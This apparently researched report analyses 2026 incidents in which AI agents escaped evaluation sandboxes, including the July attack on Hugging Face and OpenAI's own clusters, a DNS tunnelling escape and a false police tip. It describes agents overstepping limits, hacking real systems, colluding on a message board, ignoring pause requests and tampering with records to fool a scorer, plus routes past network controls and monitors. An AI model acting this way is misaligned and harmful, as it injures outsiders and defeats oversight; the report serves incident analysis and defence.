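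Anthropic revised its account a month later, on August 31. It still described a failure of operational security, but it added two alignment failures, meaning faults in the model's own conduct. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models seemed to interpret evidence in whatever way let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in order to finish a narrow task. In September, Anthropic added that it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

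The best evidence for the later account comes from resampling. Anthropic restarted a model from a chosen point in the recorded run, changed some of the evidence it saw and checked whether it acted differently. When the evidence made it clearer that the internet was real, Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge that it might do real harm, but its actions changed little. Anthropic also showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the outputs from the run one at a time, without the history. These copies were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

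The research model's decision to stop its attack, the most reassuring part of the July account, may have been luck. When Anthropic reran the model from various points, the model continued the attack in most cases. Before the attack, it had spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and had decided that it was inside a complete replica.

Opus 4.7 fits the July account better. It knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often. A clear statement of scope in the prompt might well have prevented the most damaging break-in in the July account.

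The false belief probably mattered for Mythos 5 too, since it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. But a sincere false belief should weaken gradually as evidence against it accumulates, and this one hardly weakened. Anthropic is surely correct that sealed environments would have prevented all four incidents, but the open connection only explains how Claude reached outsiders' systems, not why the models kept going. On that question, the August account is better supported, most strongly for Mythos 5.

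Newer models did better in a simulated version of the exercise, but still not well. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was a simulation, which makes the result hard to interpret. Anthropic found that its new blocking monitors reliably catch this behaviour, but that a model's mistaken reasoning can mislead some other monitors. It has given METR access to the transcripts and to its staff for an independent investigation.

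### Access that testers granted

In the UK AI Security Institute's test, by contrast, the institute deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work more like a human attacker. The agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that were in scope and several systems that were not, but it didn't explain how the agents could use the internet.

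Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. The UK AISI counted 19 events in total, two of which involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In one, Sol reused an access token that another lab's agent had left in public view, and it also registered accounts with outside networking services. In the other, it put a server containing attack code on the public internet. The server didn't work, and there is no sign that anyone connected to it.

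Anthropic had suggested in July that Claude would probably have stayed offline if the prompt had said which systems were in scope. The institute's prompt did say so, at least for the simulated networks, and the agents still acted outside them. However, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the institute's researchers as unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. Confusion about what was real may have contributed here too, even without a false statement about internet access.

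An allowlist would have been an awkward remedy because it filters only by destination. An agent would go to a code-hosting site to download a tool, but it can also publish files or use somebody else's token there. To tell these uses apart, an operator needs a proxy that inspects the type of request, or a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise.

The institute's security monitoring detected unusual data transfers, but not until July 28, three days after the test began. The institute stopped the related tests and contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it. It no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, and it has been building new network controls.

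Agents also misuse ordinary web access when nobody has asked them to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites: exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitting sensitive forms, accessing data that required a token or a fee, and using URL shorteners, as mentioned above. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic briefed the White House and notified each agency.

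The case that drew the most attention involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model. Anthropic had set it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On July 18 it landed on a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and used the police tip form to write that it might have seen someone matching the description, though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) notes that Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data and buying things, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic didn't discover the submission until September 28, and the police called the delay "unacceptable".

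In the other cases, the model had a task it couldn't finish by the permitted route. Claude Mythos Preview needed a scientific tool hosted by a university but couldn't reach it, so it found a flaw in the university's server and ran commands there. Claude Mythos 5, helping an Anthropic researcher with a statistics project, took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the database behind it without paying the fee. Anthropic calls most of this "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop.

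Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins at Irregular, and the harm seems to have been slight. In September, Anthropic argued that the misbehaviour in its four incidents was unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to conduct a cyberattack. But a statistics project is fairly ordinary use, so the milder cases suggest that the tendency to push past an obstacle isn't confined to hacking exercises, even if the most harmful forms are.

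Anthropic said in the October report that it had switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Bot Mutiny also reports that Anthropic has built tools that blocked all the described cases in its own tests, and that the company acknowledges alignment training alone is not yet enough.

### The name-lookup gap of September 20

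OpenAI had already tried to cut an agent off from the live internet before its most widely reported failure of the autumn. The agent was being trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and had to identify a person from biographical clues. Its web requests were supposed to go to a stored copy of the web. CircleID's *OpenAI Agent Bypasses Internet Restrictions Through DNS* reports that when the stored pages didn't yield an answer, the agent tried to contact outside services directly, and the network controls blocked it. It then found that the DNS resolver, which the sandbox still used for name lookups, could reach the live internet.

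This was the simplest kind of transitive path. The agent passed short questions to a public chatbot through name lookups and got the answers back by the same route, without breaking out of its sandbox or taking over the resolver. It tested the channel by asking for the capital of France, then sent 18 more questions but never identified the person. Fourteen of the 18 contained clues from its task, and four asked how it might search or browse the web through the same channel.

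The direct damage was small, but OpenAI's controls had failed in several places at once. The table gives the times of the main events that morning.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 a.m. | The agent receives its first reply from outside |
| 10:02 a.m. | OpenAI's monitoring raises its alert |
| Before 10:06 a.m. | A person acknowledges the alert |
| 12:34 p.m. | Staff stop the run by hand |

Monitoring raised an alert after about 12 minutes, which is quick compared with the incidents at Irregular. The alert failed to trigger an automatic shutdown as it should have. Staff were then unsure whether they should end the run, and it continued for two and a half hours. OpenAI later reviewed its records and found other cases of outside access through name lookups that had been given the wrong alert level.

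OpenAI had a safety case for this training, a structured argument that the risks were under control. In a statement quoted in Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company said the argument had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Both assumptions were at least partly wrong.

OpenAI stopped the run that day and later paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the model involved will not go back into training, and OpenAI planned a new run with more work on alignment. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the company added blocking at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access.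 The pause ended on October 1. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* says that by November the company had a central system that can halt a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order.

In its October post on training without live internet access, OpenAI calls the new arrangement "building an offline world". Agents get a stored collection of pages that they can search and read, so that no request has to leave the company. On September 20, the agent already had a stored copy of the web, but it got out through a supporting service that was still connected to the real one. An offline web protects outsiders only if name lookup, package installation and everything else the agent can contact are offline too.

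### What agents and testers lose offline

The UK institute turned on internet access because human attackers look things up and download tools. An agent that can do neither may score lower in tests than it would in the hands of a real criminal, and that can lead developers to choose safeguards that are too weak. Testers can reduce this problem by loading likely tools into the sandbox beforehand, though they have to guess which ones the agent will need.

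A stored copy of the web also goes out of date, and much of the real web stops working once it is stored. An agent can read a saved page, but it can't log in to a live service or find out what happens after it submits a form. Developers who want agents to handle such tasks have to build imitations of the sites. Anthropic has moved some public evaluations offline and has stopped running others that don't work there. In August, before the September pause, OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research" from tighter research environments.

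The difference between a test and reality is the hardest thing to reproduce in a sealed environment. The outcome of several of the incidents depended on whether a model would stop once it knew that its target was real. Targets in a sealed environment are never real, so a model that correctly notices this and then attacks harms nobody, and testers learn little about what it would do outside. Convincing imitations may make this problem worse. Anthropic's research model convinced itself that the whole internet was a replica, and a model trained on a stored copy of the web would have better grounds for the same conclusion.

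These are real losses, but they fall on the companies that run the tests. When a live test goes wrong, it can harm outsiders who never agreed to take part, such as the security firm whose scanner installed the malicious package. That is a strong reason to make offline testing the default and to require a justification for each exception. Anthropic takes this approach with outside testers of unreleased models and will consider internet access if the testers can reliably detect and halt a run that leaves its declared scope. In September, OpenAI's monitoring detected the problem within minutes, but the agent stayed connected until the afternoon, which suggests that halting deserves as much testing as detection.

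## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, boundary by boundary

Between July 8 and July 13, 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from sandboxes that should have been offline and got into Hugging Face's production servers. They escaped through a package service that agents had been misusing since May, and some OpenAI staff had noticed this misuse.

### The test and its shared package service

OpenAI was running the hacking test ExploitGym with reduced safeguards. The agents lacked the usual filters, the standing instructions of OpenAI's released products, and the second model that reviews risky actions. Each task named one vulnerability that the agent had to use to capture the flag.

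Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt investigated the attack for METR and Redwood Research. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), estimates that an internal OpenAI research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. GPT-5.6 Sol powered nearly all the others. The internal model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for collaboration between agents, and did not plan to release it.

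The agents installed software through the package service, OpenAI's own copy of JFrog's Artifactory. Many runs shared one login, and the service did not hide one user's activity from another. An agent could therefore see traces of agents in other sandboxes, which weakened the isolation between sandboxes before anyone exploited a flaw.

### Warnings from May to July

The trouble began in training runs, on tasks unrelated to hacking. On May 8 an agent had to complete a spreadsheet but couldn't open the online files it referred to. The agent tried to make the package service send requests on its behalf, an attack called server-side request forgery. The attempt failed but left a file on the service. On May 12 an agent that was missing a protein database reasoned that agents elsewhere might have it, and left a note on the service: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" From the next day, other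 agents found such notes and added their own, using the package service as a message board.

The shared login was enough to write these notes, so the separation between sandboxes had failed without an exploit.

The network controls failed next. By May 26, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in the package service, partly by using tips from the board. On the same day, agents in an unrelated workload found six access tokens that Hugging Face users had publicly exposed. They used the tokens to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a small relay there for web requests. OpenAI has no evidence that this episode is connected to the July attack, but agents had now used both the package service, through which the July attack reached the internet, and Hugging Face, its target.

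An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the board.

On June 26, agents in an ExploitGym run gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package service as a message board and a route to other systems. The on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Their investigation was probably the best chance to prevent the July attack, because responders could see the test, the message board and the network activity together.

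The agents carried on until their traffic crashed the service late on July 4. Responders then found the administrator-level break-in, took the service offline and rebuilt it. They removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the flawed functions and reported the vulnerability to JFrog. The rebuild also erased the message board. OpenAI restarted its cyber evaluations on July 7.

These repairs closed one route, but sandboxes could still contact a service that could contact the internet. The research model had also been trained while the board existed, and erasing the messages did not change what it had learned. OpenAI later found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced the model.

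### Out of the sandbox and onto the internet

The table lists the main steps of the July attack, with dates in UTC. The last column gives a sign of trouble at each step.

| Date | What the agents did | Boundary and control | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 8 | Reached public websites through the package service | Network controls: the service passed on requests it should have refused | A package service contacting sites that host no packages |
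| July 8 | Set up a new message board | Separation between sandboxes: failed | The same misuse that responders had seen in June |
| July 9 | Took control of the virtual machines hosting two sandboxes | Sandbox: failed | Agents with full control of the host |
| July 9 | Tried to connect to the internet directly from one host | Network controls: held | A refused connection from a sandbox's host |
| July 10 | Found and shared Hugging Face users' credentials | No technical boundary: the credentials were already public | Another company's credentials on the board |
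| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's own defences: failed at first, then detected the attack | Malicious datasets uploaded to Hugging Face |

The agent that OpenAI's controls blocked on July 9 later got online through the package service, as other agents had been doing since just after midnight on July 8. Taking over its host had not helped it get online, because it still had to use a route that was open from inside the sandbox. A stronger sandbox alone would therefore probably not have prevented the attack. Cutting the package service off from the internet, or filling it in advance with approved packages, would have closed the most important route out.

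In its first disclosure, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models got out by moving through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. The technical report of August 26, which is based on a much longer investigation, instead identifies the package service as the principal way out and treats the agents' moves through OpenAI's internal systems separately.

The refused connection on July 9 showed that a control was working. It could also have served as a warning, but OpenAI's table of key events lists no alert between July 5 and July 19.

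### A message board with about 1,200 agents

The main message board of the July attack started with an agent whose task was unsolvable. The agent had to exploit a flaw in a program, but after several hours it concluded that the flaw could not reveal the flag because the program discarded the flawed code's output. It had noticed that many other agents were using the package service, and late on July 8 it posted a request for ideas.

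Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of July 13, the board held more than 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents used it, a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched.

These agents divided up the work. One had the same task as the agent that had started the board and a much larger budget, so it took over that agent's notes and went on to send hundreds of assignments to others. Agents near the end of their budgets ran experiments that could ruin their own task but might teach the group something. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached. But agents also overwrote one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

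Unsolvable tasks were a major reason agents came to the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These tasks make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to join in, which fits the idea that they turned to the board after running out of legitimate options.

ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks cannot be solved in the intended way, which is more than the share OpenAI's models had never solved. The two figures may be compatible, because in OpenAI's version a model could have "solved" such a task by getting the flag some other way.

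### From exposed credentials to Hugging Face's servers

The agents needed a better base on the internet than a package service that could only relay requests. On July 9 they took over a test application running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal's chief technology officer, Akshat Bubna, told Reuters that a customer had left the application open for anyone on the internet to run code (quoted in Willison, 2026). Modal's own isolation held, but the customer's misconfiguration gave the agents a machine where they could run scripts freely and from which they later attacked Hugging Face.

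The agents became interested in Hugging Face because of the test. One agent found a dataset there that recorded another model's attempts at CyberGym, a related set of hacking tasks, but the dataset's owner had to approve each reader. The agent asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials. On July 10 another agent found 14 sets of user credentials in a public Hugging Face dataset, confirmed that they allowed changes to the accounts, and posted them on the board.

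Early on July 11, the agent that had found the credentials uploaded a malicious dataset. Hugging Face processes datasets on servers called workers, and the worker that opened this one returned private files, including credentials for production systems. That afternoon another agent used a different flaw to run its own commands on a worker.

In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one worker to having administrator-level access across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. Over the whole attack, they ran code on 41 production workers, took full control of at least one underlying machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They also collected credentials for databases, cloud accounts, the company's messaging system and its private network. They used the private-network credentials to get past the network protections around the source code.

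About 700 agents took part. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined it. Fortune (2026) reports that Hugging Face counted some 17,600 actions, most of which failed. The failures did little to slow the agents, because hundreds of them were trying different routes and sharing whatever worked.

Hugging Face seems to have been lucky. At about 01:30 on July 12, many of the agents stopped at once, including all the main coordinators investigators identified. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process killed the runs, but they don't know which. The attack was already fading when Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on July 13.

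Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no tampering with public models, datasets or applications, and the company's published software was clean. The agents did modify a private code repository and propose a change to the company's source code, but that change never went into a release.

### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. It uses language models to sort security alerts, and a combination of signals pointed to a break-in. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, safety filters blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. It has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that its response that weekend was slower than it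 wanted.

On July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it did not know whose model was responsible. OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked the company whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. The technical report dates this inquiry to July 17, while *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates it to July 16.

OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on July 19, but the alert concerned what agents were then doing inside OpenAI's own infrastructure. Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later. They found Hugging Face credentials in the files they recovered, and on July 20 they asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials, and its investigators had found the address of OpenAI's package service. The two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident,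 and OpenAI disclosed it publicly the next day.

OpenAI therefore discovered the attack on Hugging Face a week after it ended, while investigating something else. In this round of tests, agents had first reached the internet 11 days before the alert.

OpenAI now uses a system that monitors a model's written reasoning as the model works. The company says this system would have caught the first relevant activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. In July, an earlier version covered many training runs and most internal coding agents, but OpenAI had not applied it to these evaluations.

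The claim is plausible, because agents wrote openly about the board and about attacking Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it had already studied, and Wijk and colleagues could not check the result because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the effectiveness of safeguards. It is also unclear whether an alert "more than a day before" the break-in would have come before the agents got online on July 8. An alert also helps only if responders act on it, and in June they had one, found its cause and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm.

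### Solutions or the scorer?

On July 21, OpenAI wrote that its models had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym". In August it still called the search for solutions online a primary driver of the attack. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, similarly told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was mapping out what it could do. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

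This second explanation depends on a mistake the agents made. Within hours of starting the board, they had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags and could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag. OpenAI's version did not, so the flags they already had would have been enough to pass, and breaking into Hugging Face did not improve their scores.

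Wijk and colleagues examined 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for recruitment, on the morning of July 11. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scorer, and 89 showed an interest in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. They found that the main motive was the scorer for about 60% of the agents and solutions or records for about 30%. An AI model did this sorting, and the investigators did not have time to check it carefully.

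The two explanations probably fit different stages. The first requests for material on Hugging Face, on July 8, and the interest in another model's CyberGym attempts both concerned the test exercises themselves. By July 11 the agents could produce the flags, and many were confident that their tasks were impossible, so a list of answers would have been little use to them. OpenAI partly supports this view in its August account, acknowledging that reasoning about the scorer kept many agents attacking Hugging Face days after they had the correct flag. Some agents had no clear plan. The first one to run commands on Hugging Face's servers hoped to find untried ideas in old logs and to help the wider group.

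The difference in goals matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions better would have done little to stop agents that were trying to fool a scorer. Letting an agent report a broken task and stop would help in either case, and OpenAI says it is now training its models to do that.

Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One wrote in its reasoning that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In the incidents at Irregular, by contrast, several models had persuaded themselves that the systems they attacked were part of an exercise.

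Other agents' messages could override such doubts. One agent hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and it treated the message as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part. When one agent suggested emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, another vetoed the idea as social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human about the misconduct, and none in which an agent tried to.

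### How much the outside investigators could see

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, though OpenAI had at first planned two days. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis. Until the third visit, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, covering roughly 30% of the relevant activity. They rewrote much of their report after OpenAI supplied a fuller set. To test how complete the final set of about 1,300 transcripts was, they drew 100 board messages at random and traced 93 to the exact action that produced them, so their counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable.

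The investigators' findings about motives and reasoning are less certain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. These agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it misled them. Some agents in the attack had also altered parts of their own action records, apparently to deceive the automated scorer rather than people.

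The investigators could not question the research model, which OpenAI had locked away, and did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the investigators' text, but they say the cuts left out nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

OpenAI also limited their examination to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the transcripts they read date from July 7 or later. They therefore did not investigate the training runs in May, where the message board began, or the agents' break-in to OpenAI's infrastructure, which continued until July 19.

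## The developer's internal infrastructure

OpenAI's agents also attacked OpenAI's own systems from June 26 until July 19. Almost everything public about these break-ins comes from OpenAI's technical report. OpenAI had outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, check the report's key findings.

### What lies behind the sandbox

AI developers train and test models on clusters, which are groups of machines run as a single pool. Cluster-management software decides which program runs on which machine. Anyone with administrator rights over that software can usually start a program on any machine in the pool and read other programs' data there.

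Those programs depend on several other systems. Shared services, such as a package mirror, serve thousands of programs at once. An identity system issues tokens, short pieces of data that a service checks to identify the caller and determine what the caller may do. A secrets store keeps passwords and keys so engineers don't have to write them into their code. A build system turns source code into working software and often installs it, so it needs permission to change other systems.

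Besides its research clusters, a developer has business systems (such as payroll, sales records and staff chat) and storage for its model weights. If these all share logins and administrators, a break-in at one can spread to the rest. Keeping them separate means that an intruder who controls a research cluster still has to find a way into the others.

### How lateral movement works

Lateral movement means using access to one system to gain access to others on the same network. Suppose an intruder exploits a software flaw to take over a package service. The service logs in to a database, so its files contain the database password. If an engineer has reused that password for the secrets store, the intruder can read the keys to many other systems. The intruder needs no further software flaws after the first. Each login uses valid credentials and comes from a machine that the other systems already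 trust, so the activity is hard to distinguish from ordinary work.

An agent on the open internet can attack anyone, but it reaches its developer's systems much as any outsider does, through the few services the company has exposed. An agent inside the developer's network can contact services whose designers expected calls only from colleagues and their programs. It may also have a valid login from the start, as OpenAI's agents did for the package service, and it can change network settings in ways that let outsiders in. However, the developer can switch off the machines that an agent inside its network is using.

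### The takeover of the package service

Since late May, agents had been using OpenAI's package service to reach websites. On June 12 they got it to send a request to an internal address and return the response. The response was only the service's own version number, but it showed that the agents could also use the service to probe systems inside the network.

On June 26, a flaw in how the service renewed tokens let agents exchange the shared login for administrator rights. They then created two administrator accounts, so they no longer needed the flaw to get back in.

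The scanning alert came the next day, and the on-call staff let the run continue. On June 29, agents ran their own commands on the service for the first time, using add-on programs they had installed. Stopping the run on June 27 would probably have prevented this, although the unauthorised accounts already existed by then. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice, but it says agents can behave in new ways that don't fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

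The agents kept their administrator access until July 5, when responders looking into the service's crash found an unauthorised account, the add-on programs and changed settings.

### The poisoned image of July 9

Whoever controls a package service can influence what other people's programs install. OpenAI does not report that agents tampered with any packages in June, but on July 9 an agent tried something similar on the rebuilt service.

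The agent targeted a container image, a set of files from which a new container starts. The agent exploited a previously unknown flaw in how the service stored copies of outside images. This caused the service to save an image that agents had prepared and give it the name of a trusted image from the CyberGym tasks. Security engineers call this a supply-chain attack because the victim installs malicious software from a source it trusts.

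According to OpenAI, the agent was trying to get the target machine in its own exercise to load the image, which would have given the agent control of the machine and let it complete the task. The image could also have reached any other job that requested the trusted image. OpenAI confirmed that the substitution had worked but found no evidence that any job loaded or ran the poisoned image.

### A different model with the same keys

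On July 13, agents regained administrator rights through another unknown flaw and stole the key that the package service used to sign its tokens. The service accepted any token with a valid signature, so whoever held the key could create a token for any user, including an administrator. The owner has to replace the key to stop this, because deleting accounts or changing passwords has no effect on it. OpenAI did not yet know that the key had been stolen. It later found that the key had also been copied to an outside site.

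Six days later, in a separate test, agents running a different model found what the earlier agents had left in a part of the service's storage that needed no login: the encrypted key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging tokens. They used these to make themselves administrators again.

These agents needed neither contact with the earlier ones nor a program still running on the service. Stopping a run ends its agents, but the files they saved elsewhere remain. After a compromise, the developer therefore has to shut down the agents and search every shared storage area they could write to.

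The second model belonged to the same family as Astra, then OpenAI's next planned release. OpenAI describes the two as distinct models with different post-training, the later stage of training that shapes much of a model's behaviour. In a separate post, OpenAI said that Astra "was not involved in exploiting Hugging Face". The two statements are compatible, but only the technical report discloses that a model from Astra's family had attacked OpenAI.

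### Control of a research cluster

Also on July 19, agents broke out of a container that ran the package service. They adapted a published exploit for a recent flaw in the Linux kernel. The exploit gave them control of the host machine, from which they could move to connected systems. A prompt kernel update would probably have blocked it.

By the end of the day, agents had administrator control of a research cluster and had obtained tokens for OpenAI's secrets store, its cloud identity system and the build system of its research environment. They also created load balancers, which accept traffic from the internet and pass it to internal machines. OpenAI says these may have exposed a limited part of the research environment to outsiders.

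The table gives the main events in UTC.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 | OpenAI's monitoring raises an alert about unusual identity requests |
| 14:43 | Agents steal build-system tokens and read 956 secrets |
| 15:59 | Agents take control of a machine that hosts the package service |
| 16:35 | Agents start a privileged container in the cluster, and soon afterwards one succeeds in opening a copy of a machine's disk |
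| 17:00 | An agent takes over the connection points of a test target that other agents are using |
| 17:34 | An agent captures the flag in its exercise |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the runs |

All the agent actions in the table came after the alert, so a faster response might have prevented most of the damage. The agents kept working on the test throughout. One captured its flag with the kind of exploit the exercise called for, three minutes before responders began stopping the runs. But once an agent controls a target that others are connecting to, the testers can't fully trust the others' results either.

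Responders removed 22 administrator accounts created by agents and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. OpenAI then began rebuilding the whole cluster, along with its database and storage.

### Did this help the attack on Hugging Face?

OpenAI said that these actions did not contribute to the Hugging Face attack. This must be true of the events of July 19, because the attack had ended six days earlier. The poisoned image also had a different purpose, and no job is known to have run it.

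OpenAI's statement covers only some of what agents did to its internal systems. The package service, which was the agents' main route to the internet, was also internal infrastructure. Agents stored the parts of the poisoned image in an outside account that they had entered with exposed credentials. They used the same account to hold stolen credentials and attack code for Hugging Face.

### Cathedral's route into Anthropic

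In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral showed that attackers can get into an AI developer without touching its research clusters. Cathedral, founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, ran AI agents against Anthropic under Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting flaws. As Yildirim reports in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (2026), Cathedral said its agents found paths to sensitive information in less than 12 hours. The agents used flaws in other companies' business software.

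Anthropic says that Cathedral had first spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The two accounts are compatible if the 12 hours cover only the successful approach. The failed attempts are modest evidence that Anthropic's software was harder to attack than its suppliers', though only Anthropic has described them.

Cathedral's draft report, which *The Washington Post* reviewed, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, details of job offers and staff chat about advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, including some business contact details and basic user account records. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that Cathedral did not reach customer conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights.

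Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. According to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), Anthropic disabled the affected software until the suppliers confirmed a fix, and informed federal officials. The company found no sign that anyone else had used the flaws.

The companies disagree about how much the intrusion matters. Cathedral says in its draft that weaknesses in ordinary business software are enough to endanger the infrastructure of the most advanced organisations. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and did not disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral sells AI security tools to government and business, so it gains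 from alarming results, while Anthropic has an interest in playing them down.

Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at the *Post*'s invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought the researchers had found a significant problem. He said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a difficult risk for everyone, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

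Based on the published facts, this was a serious breach of business systems, and there is no evidence that Anthropic's research clusters were breached. The two are not fully separate, though, because staff discuss unreleased models in chat. An intruder who reads those messages can learn about research without entering a research system, and could use names and details from them to deceive employees.

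The table compares what the intruders reached at the two companies.

| Asset | OpenAI, June–July | Anthropic, October |
|---|---|---|
| Research infrastructure | Package service, one cluster, secrets store and build-system tokens | None reported |
| Business systems | None reported | Parts of the sales, human resources and IT systems |
| Customer data | No impact, according to OpenAI | Some contact details and account records, but no conversations |
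| Model weights | None reported | Not reached, according to Anthropic |

"None reported" does not mean that an asset was out of reach. OpenAI has not published a list of what the 956 secrets could give access to, so outsiders can't judge how much further the agents might have gone.

### Controls inside the network

The most basic control is least privilege, which means giving each person and program only the access needed for its job. This limits what an intruder gains from a break-in. On July 19, agents used credentials from a compromised machine to read those 956 secrets, and it is hard to see why one machine would need so many. Both companies say they have since reduced standing access, meaning permissions that remain in place even when no one is using them. Anthropic's reduction covers systems that contain customer data as well as those with weights.

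Short-lived credentials limit how long an intruder can use a stolen login. On July 9, OpenAI's rebuilt package service gave agents tokens valid for a year, though the agents' later attempts to use them to gain administrator rights failed. Tokens that expired after an hour would have been much less useful. But short lifetimes do little against someone who has the signing key and can make new tokens, so the key needs stronger protection than the tokens. Neither company listed shorter lifetimes among the changes it published in August.

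Anthropic now requires its internal services to verify each other's identity before they communicate, so a request no longer gets through merely because it comes from inside the network. The check is less useful once an agent has taken over a genuine service, because the agent can then use that service's identity.

Developers can also retire shared services. Rebuilding the package service had not kept agents out, so after July 19 OpenAI removed it from the research environment. Anthropic has retired some shared internal services and older configurations. Each removal takes away a common target and a place where agents can leave files for one another, but engineers must then find another way to supply the software their jobs need.

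OpenAI has also added the independent layers that its research environment had lacked. It isolates high-risk jobs from the network at both the sandbox and the cluster. It now restricts what a compromised service can do to its own network boundary, and it has blocked the creation of internet-facing load balancers. Monitoring needs to be independent too, because the secrets that agents read included credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

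OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception, typically fake files or credentials that no legitimate program has a reason to access, so any access suggests an intruder. They should be especially useful against lateral movement, in which most individual steps look like normal logins.

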